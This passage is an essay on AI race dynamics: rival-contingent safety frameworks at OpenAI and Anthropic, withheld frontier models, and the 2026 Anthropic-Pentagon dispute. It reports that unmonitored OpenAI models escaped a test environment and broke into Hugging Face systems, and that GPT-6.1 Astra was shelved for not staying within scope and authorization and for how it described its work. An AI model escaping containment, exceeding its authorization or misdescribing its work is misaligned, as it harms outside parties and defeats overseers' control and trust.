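| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table matches their description only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair.)

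Let p be the chance that the rival is holding back. Restraint is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, about 11%. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still good enough.

The low threshold depends on the assumption that a lone winner gets only 2. If it got 9, each state would need to be more than 50% sure of the other's restraint. If it got more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. War, loss of control and the end of democracy are all reasons to think winning is worth little. A president who expects to avoid all three would value winning much more and race, so the disagreement is mostly about the lone winner's payoff.

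Katzke and Futerman may also be too confident in inspection. They say that a project to build superintelligence would stand out from civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres. But companies build such data centres to train commercial models, and those models might lead to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman admit that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites would make an agreement harder to check. DeepSeek released R1 a month after they finished the paper. If rivals cannot tell what the other side is building, MAIM and mutual restraint both become harder to sustain, because each depends on seeing a race begin.

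Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 from weaker assumptions. They don't assume that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage, because states that merely fear such an advantage may become quick to attack. They also don't assume that governments are well informed. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but also leads them to underestimate the danger of losing control. They do assume that careless development is faster than safe development and that the threat of misaligned AI is serious enough to act on.

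Rendall and colleagues describe three risks for a country that joins the race. It could lose, start a war, or build something that escapes human control. A war might begin because each side trusts AI with more military decisions and has less time to think in a crisis. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating nuclear launch decisions, suggests that a state afraid of falling behind might hand even those decisions to a machine. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute. The least careful developer may decide whether humans keep control of AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and several of the programmes were run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

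Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead to work on safety. The plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence, and then to accept American terms or lose a confrontation without doing more harm than the United States could bear. The American government must also want to slow down at the crucial moment, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. *Winning the Race* does call for research into controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, but funding research is much easier than giving up part of a lead.

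Of the three risks, losing is the weakest reason not to race, because a country that stays out can lose too. If the other side is going to build superintelligence regardless, staying out only guarantees second place. Rendall and colleagues answer that China does not appear to be racing. They also recommend that states share what they learn about safety, which would help even if China were racing, because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

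### What China is racing for

Much of the American debate therefore depends on what China wants, and its published policy suggests it mainly wants AI to be widely adopted. The 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030 but set no date for AGI. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI Plus" policy, which calls for the use of AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its targets of more than 70% use of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 fit RAND's marathon much better than Aschenbrenner's sprint.

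The heads of Chinese AI companies, by contrast, talk about building AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told Chinese interviewers in 2023 and 2024 that AGI was his company's goal and that it was short of advanced chips rather than money. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI his company's main objective in February 2025, and that September he described superintelligence as the stage beyond it. Americans noticed these statements. Wu and Liang may mean what they say, as may Altman and Amodei, but executives' ambitions alone do not show that either Beijing or Washington has a programme to build superintelligence.

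A government could adopt a company's goal as its own. AI Frontiers notes that leading Chinese developers have close ties to the state and must assist it on request, so Beijing could quickly take over a successful project. It also assumes that China wants to win the race just as the United States does. But most of its evidence (the 2017 plan, the earlier *Made in China 2025* and the laboratories' own references to the 2030 goal) concerns general leadership in AI, which a country can want without believing that one system will decide everything.

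Chinese behaviour is better evidence than the speeches. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and a government that expected those models to bring it a monopoly of power would be unlikely to allow this. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. But a state that is behind and short of chips may favour openness as a way to catch up, and may change its mind once it has something worth hiding. A secret programme would also be missing from the public record, though the data centres it needed would be hard to hide.

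Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned about race rhetoric with Cave in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). He concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, think that some people telling the story believe it and that others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain from competition exaggerated a foreign threat.

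American policy gives this criticism some support. Fear of China helped companies argue against regulation, yet Nvidia won permission to sell more chips to China. Both outcomes benefit the industry, but only the first makes sense as a way to win a race. Still, companies that benefit from the race story can be right about the facts, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about who created that story. It doesn't show that Chinese companies are uninterested in superintelligence or that Beijing will stay uninterested.

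On the public evidence, China's government is competing for adoption, industrial strength and independence from American chips, while some of its companies pursue AGI with the chips they can get. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing. Signs of such a shift would be fairly visible. The state might gather scarce chips into one project, forbid companies to publish their best models, or restrict what leading researchers can say and where they can travel.

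## Release speed and safety rules tied to rivals, 2025 to 2026

As Washington took up the language of a race with China, American developers began tying their own safety rules to what their rivals did. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. The safeguards in those early versions depended mainly on what the model could do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allowed its safeguards to depend also on what a competitor had done, and in February 2026 Anthropic rebuilt its policy around a similar idea.

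### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous models into two levels. A "High" model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

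The clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements for that type of capability, but only if it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and acknowledges the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to back up that claim.

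OpenAI's reason is that a rival's careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusals mostly inconvenience its own customers. This reasoning makes sense for misuse, but much less sense for a model that does harm without anyone asking it to, because a rival's badly controlled system doesn't make OpenAI's easier to control.

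The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Once a dangerous model is on the market, each additional release can seem to add little risk, but several together can add a lot. Fortune (2025) named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among the clause's critics. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the companies' safety policies, found the new framework clearer than the old one. But he wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

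OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI has no duty to announce that a rival has influenced the result of this review. A competitor's carelessness could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards seem sufficient without anyone invoking the clause.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

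Anthropic's original, stricter policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safety procedures, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this requirement with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and a second list of measures the whole industry should take. Anthropic says of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

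Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem, in which one party's restraint achieves little unless the others also hold back. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

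Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons for the new policy. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For biological weapons, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that it was high. Stronger models are also available before such trials finish. Second, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

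Version 3.0 still contains promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation, as Anthropic judges it | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their level of safety, and to delay until it can |
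| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race with at least one careless rival, and Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, even though that is when competition puts the most pressure on safety. Its promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic had revised this threshold twice and admitted that it was difficult to put into practice.

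Anthropic has since stressed that it may pause in other circumstances too. In the July version, it says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. But this doesn't commit the company to a pause, so its rivals can't count on one.

Some critics accept part of Anthropic's reasoning. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* calls the case against pausing alone serious but says it proves less than it seems to. One weakness is that the argument treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, whereas the race to the top depends on changing it. In its announcement, Anthropic credits the 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that one of its new safety reports had a parallel in Anthropic's policy. If competitors copy strict rules, they may also copy looser ones.

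In Anthropic's defence, it could have kept the old promise in name by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It says it considered this but decided it would undermine the policy's purpose. Anthropic also made it somewhat harder for itself to use rivals as an excuse. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, it must publish its reasoning and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight of the company.

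### How two companies can loosen each other's rules

OpenAI's clause would be fairly stable if companies could measure each other's safeguards accurately. Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards that score 80 on some scale, and B drops to 60. A may then lower its safeguards too, but it has to stay above 60. B can't use the same clause to go lower, because A's safeguards are still stronger, so the decline stops there.

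Mistakes can keep it going. Let r be the rival's true level, e the amount by which a company underestimates it and m the margin by which the company intends to stay ahead. The company then believes that it can lower its safeguards to

r − e + m.

Suppose both companies start at a safety level of 80, underestimate each other by 10 points and aim to stay 5 points ahead. A thinks B is at 70 and moves to 75. B then thinks A is at 65 and moves to 70. A moves to 65, B moves to 60, and so on, with each company convinced that it is more careful than the other. The decline continues as long as the underestimate, e, is larger than the intended lead, m, even though neither company has been reckless or broken its own rules.

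A company could plausibly underestimate a rival's safeguards, because it knows all of its own protections but only some of its rival's. Developers keep many security measures secret. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to look at "any public evidence" of other developers' safeguards, but that evidence may leave out the best ones.

Better verification would make e smaller. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and see a nearly complete version of its risk reports. But it requires this review only when the public report on a "highly capable" model leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for it. A competitor deciding whether to invoke a clause would need a similar review of every model that could trigger it.

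A common legal minimum would stop the decline, whatever the companies believed about each other. If the law required at least 70 points, A and B would stop there, much as the minimum safety level helped in the 2013 model. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI models partly do this by making developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but publishing a framework is different from meeting a fixed level of protection. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet these legal requirements, notes that the company's voluntary practices sometimes go further than the law. Competition can lead companies to weaken or drop such voluntary practices without breaking the law.

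Requiring a large gap before a company can use the clause would also help. Suppose a company could lower its safeguards only when its rival appeared to be at least 20 points below it. In the example, each company thinks the other is 10 points lower, so neither moves. If B really dropped to 60, A would think B was at 50 and move to 55. B would then think A was at 45, only 15 points below itself, and could not lower its safeguards further. A would mistakenly end up less careful than B, but the decline would stop.

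The two companies' actual rules could interact in a similar way. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards in response to a third developer, Anthropic might no longer have strong evidence that all its competitors were careful, and its promise to match them would lapse. If Anthropic then released a dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI would have grounds to loosen its safeguards again. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change. In explaining its 2026 releases, it has mentioned stronger safeguards and slower launches, but not a rival's lower standards.

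### How fast the releases came

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the lead in model capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader kept its place for about seven weeks. A company that repeated OpenAI's six-month review of GPT-4 could expect the lead to change hands three or four times before it launched. The count shows how quickly rivals can overtake a company that waits, but like the closely spaced flagship releases of November 2026, it doesn't prove that developers were reacting to each other.

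It also makes Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead look less useful. The promise requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and such evidence will be rare when leads last only weeks. But Epoch can compare only the models it can test, and a developer's lead in internal models may be longer or shorter.

The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its new framework shortly after reports in April 2025 that it was giving testers only days to test its models. OpenAI said in the framework that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. It planned to add slower "deep dives" by experts if the test results warranted them.

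This is a reasonable answer for small updates, since an automated test can run in hours and a company can repeat it on every version. It works less well for dangers nobody has thought to test for, such as those that took testers two months to find in GPT-4. Short tests aren't always a response to rivals, either. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, because staff had been putting frequent testing ahead of thorough testing to meet the company's own timetable.

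Companies sometimes released models before publishing their safety documentation. In March 2025, Google opened to the public a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it called experimental, and it published the model card, a report on the model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. That April, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". When a report is late or missing, outsiders can't check a company's tests before people start using the model, though the company may still have run them.

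In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had impressed reviewers, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, as Pichai had done at Google three years earlier. He told staff to put improving ChatGPT ahead of other projects, including advertising. This is clear evidence that a competitor changed OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence about safety, because the known delays were to other products. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, within two weeks of the code red. Developers can't train such a model from scratch that quickly, so the code red could have affected only the last stages of the work.

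### Models that companies held back

The strongest evidence that companies were not simply racing to release models is Anthropic's decision in spring 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It gave up sales to everyone else, at least for a time, even though its new policy contained no general promise to delay.

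OpenAI faced a similar decision in August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it concluded that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the framework, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on them from a general instruction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release.

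The episode also exposed a gap in the rules. In 2025 OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It didn't announce a rewrite until 18 August, eleven days after it warned about Astra (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, first to a limited number of organisations and then to paying subscribers. *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, reports that the public version refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing a working attack on a software flaw. OpenAI planned to give vetted specialists fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. By limiting particular features, OpenAI could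 sell most of the model's capabilities within a month of its first warning, so both competition and caution influenced the launch.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case to explain as racing. OpenAI held the model back in late September because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model described its work to users. Business customers care about both faults, so OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation with them as well as with the public. It still gave up a launch while its rivals carried on.

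Those rivals used the time. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), a Japanese article, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost less than Astra and scored higher on the overall index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving version 6.1 and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. It scored 62 on the index, behind Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Carbon at 60. OpenAI also cut its standard prices for input and output by 20%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed with 61, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI lost its lead on this measure because of the delay but stayed in the leading group. That suggests a company can sometimes wait a couple of months without serious harm, at least if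 it has money and a strong product on the market.

*OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), an article on the Russian-language technology site InfoCity, reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI sold both to ordinary subscribers from the first day, with more monitoring and stricter filters. This level of ability had disrupted the company's plans in August, but by November it was part of a standard product. Either the safeguards had improved enough to manage the risk or the company had become used to it, and outsiders would need to see the test results to know which.

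### Models in use before release

Delaying a model's release slows the competition for customers but does not necessarily slow the race to build more capable AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. During internal deployment, employees can already use the model to write code and run experiments for the next model.

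Suppose a company's next model would take six months to build with existing tools, and its new model makes that work one and a half times as fast. If the company delays the new model's release by three months but lets its researchers use it immediately, they finish the next model in four months, the same as without the delay. If the company also bars its researchers from using the new model for those three months, they do half the work at the old speed and the rest in two months, so they finish in five months, one month later.

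Withholding a model could speed up its developer's research. The developer can run experiments on chips that would have served customers, and rivals can't train their own models on the withheld model's outputs. But the developer also loses revenue it needs to buy more chips, so a long delay could eventually slow it down. A leading developer with plenty of cash might accept that loss, and outsiders could see the delay as restraint.

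GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI has rated High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Under the company's 2025 framework, a model with this rating is about as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. On its own, the rating requires only stronger security. If OpenAI's staff went on using GPT-6.1 Astra after the company shelved it, the decision reduced OpenAI's sales but may have slowed its research only a little.

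Limits on release also do not prevent harm that begins inside a company. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Standart reports that an internal research model, never intended for the public, played the main role. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model. OpenAI has since required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to their computing costs. Unlike a delayed launch, this monitoring takes resources away from research, as did OpenAI's pauses in training that summer and autumn.

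The companies' rules partly cover internal use. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to important agents that only its staff use, and it requires protection against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. Anthropic's risk reports cover some internal models, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its researchers can use the model during that time, which is more than half of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead.

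## Governments and developers contest control of the models, 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves who could use models that might break into well-protected computer systems. A government can leave such decisions to the company if it sees AI as an ordinary product, but it has much more reason to step in if it believes the race will settle the balance of power. The winning company would then own a capability that the state's armed forces need and its enemies fear, and the company might use it against the state.

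Several people expected this conflict. Christiano argued in 2014 that a state was more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let the company take over, and Brockman's 2017 plan for OpenAI ended with a government project. In a 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence.

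### From buying models to owning them

A state's mildest way to influence a developer is to buy from it. A contract can specify what a model must do, but the state's influence depends on how much the developer wants the business. A procurement ban is stronger if it also bars the state's other suppliers from doing business with the developer, since a defence contractor that must choose between the Pentagon and an AI developer will usually choose the Pentagon.

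Export controls determine which foreign customers a developer may sell to, which reduces its revenue abroad but doesn't restrict its own research. A licensing system would let officials block a release at home as well. Audits inform a government, but it can use the findings only if it has the power to act on them. Unlike the other measures, audits can cover models that a company uses internally and never sells.

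Governments could go further by taking ownership of developers. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel. A similar stake in an AI developer would give the state a share of the profits and perhaps a vote, though a founder whose shares carry extra votes could still outvote it. Full nationalisation would give the state the chips and the unreleased models, but it could not make the researchers stay. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within days. An American president would probably also need approval from Congress to nationalise a developer. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

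The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government more control over a company than buying from it would, but less than owning it. It lets the president require companies to put government orders first. It is unclear whether the act could force a developer to supply a model without the usual restrictions, a question that nearly arose in February 2026.

### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the contract already allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons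 kill without a person making the decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not change a model or switch it off after delivery. The Pentagon did not object to the limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

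That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. That objection could disappear as models improve. It objected to surveillance because AI makes possible what "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may lawfully hold many separate records about a person, and AI could combine them into a detailed account of that person's life. More capable models would worsen this problem, so the objection would remain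 until the law changed.

The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no say in lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a December meeting that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception. If his account is right, this is the Pentagon's best argument, because no commander under attack should have to call a company for permission. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But he didn't identify anything the company had done to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

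### Exclude or compel

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

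Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. As bargaining they make more sense. Suppose r is what the Pentagon loses by accepting a supplier's restrictions, and g is what it loses by switching to the next best model. It does better to switch if

r > g.

In a close race, the government can credibly threaten to buy elsewhere because another company has a model that is nearly as good. If one developer were far ahead of its rivals, the government would have to accept that developer's restrictions or use force, and it would be unlikely to accept them if it believed the winner of the race would control the century. A company that wins by a wide margin should therefore expect more coercion from its own state, even though it has more to bargain with.

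Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth issued the supply-chain designation about an hour later. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but he required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

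OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a memo to staff, published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly obtained as "safety theater". Whether or not the safeguards were sound, a rival's willingness to sign had made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic. The companies were competing over what they would let a customer do rather than how fast they could build, a kind of race to the bottom that the 2013 model leaves out.

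The episode is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had motives other than profit. The company risked the contract and, by its own later account in court, hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in other business. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company seeking a veto would have little reason to do. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic with recruits and private customers, so commercial motives can't be ruled out altogether.

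The government's behaviour is harder to reconcile with its stated fears. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language, writing "I think we are very close here". In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, and news reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency was starting to use it. Because no competitor could match the model, it raised g, and at least part of the government returned to Anthropic.

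### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company had to challenge each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |
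| Designation under that law | Struck down | In force |
| Still open in late 2026 | Government's appeal against an earlier injunction | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

Lin closed the case in the California trial court on 27 August, but the government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit was still open in October, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online database of court cases. Reports that the dispute ended in August are right only about the trial court.

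The law at issue in California concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 with foreign attacks on military technology in mind. Before using it, the defence secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found no record of what other measures the Pentagon had considered. The case for the designation rested entirely on a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions.

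In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later backed away from this claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, based partly on the company's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the law. She blocked the measures, including the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, but wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI suppliers.

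The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military AI during a war. In the same order, it called the legal questions "novel and difficult" (The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

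In September Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation by two votes to one. They read the second law, passed in 2018, as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product, which they took to include arranging or controlling it, so a company can be a supply-chain risk without intending harm. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised.

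Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The two rulings can partly coexist, because the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. But they clash on free speech, where Lin found retaliation and the appeals court found none. They also emphasise different facts. Lin focused on the fact that Anthropic could do nothing to a model it had already delivered. The majority's concern makes more sense for the next model, because Anthropic trains each one and the Pentagon can't be sure that testing will reveal every restriction.

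But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by choosing another supplier. The designation also controls what the Pentagon's contractors use, and the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon might treat a supplier's ordinary safeguards as a security risk. Anthropic made a similar argument in its 13 October request for a rehearing, claiming that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

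Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broad legal questions. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

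Meanwhile the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still buy it. These restrictions are much narrower than those Hegseth announced in February. Even while defending the first designation, the Justice Department had told Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Anthropic's record stock-market debut in November went ahead with the second designation still in force. A procurement ban gives the government little leverage over a company with enough private customers, although it might have ruined a smaller one.

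### China's hold over its laboratories

The Chinese government has most of the same powers and faces fewer obstacles to using them. Under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, Chinese organisations must support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese developer would have no clear legal basis for refusing its country's army two uses of a model.

The Chinese state also gains considerable power over companies by taking small stakes in them. In 2021 a state-backed investor acquired 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. Under Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public.

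The nearest Chinese parallel to the Anthropic dispute came in November 2020, when regulators stopped the stock-market debut of the payments company Ant Group less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. Ma did not take the regulators to court, whereas Anthropic sued within days of its designation, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it. Both governments can punish a technology company that defies them, but an American company can make the government justify its actions in court and sometimes win.

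Beijing's control has limits too. The Chinese government can tell a laboratory what to build and forbid it to publish, but once a company has let people around the world download a model, neither the company nor the state can control how they use it.

### Whether the public should own the winner

The argument for public control begins with legitimacy. Hegseth wrote in February that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Many people who dislike his methods could agree with that principle. A company answers to its owners, and voters can't remove a chief executive who makes a bad decision about war or surveillance.

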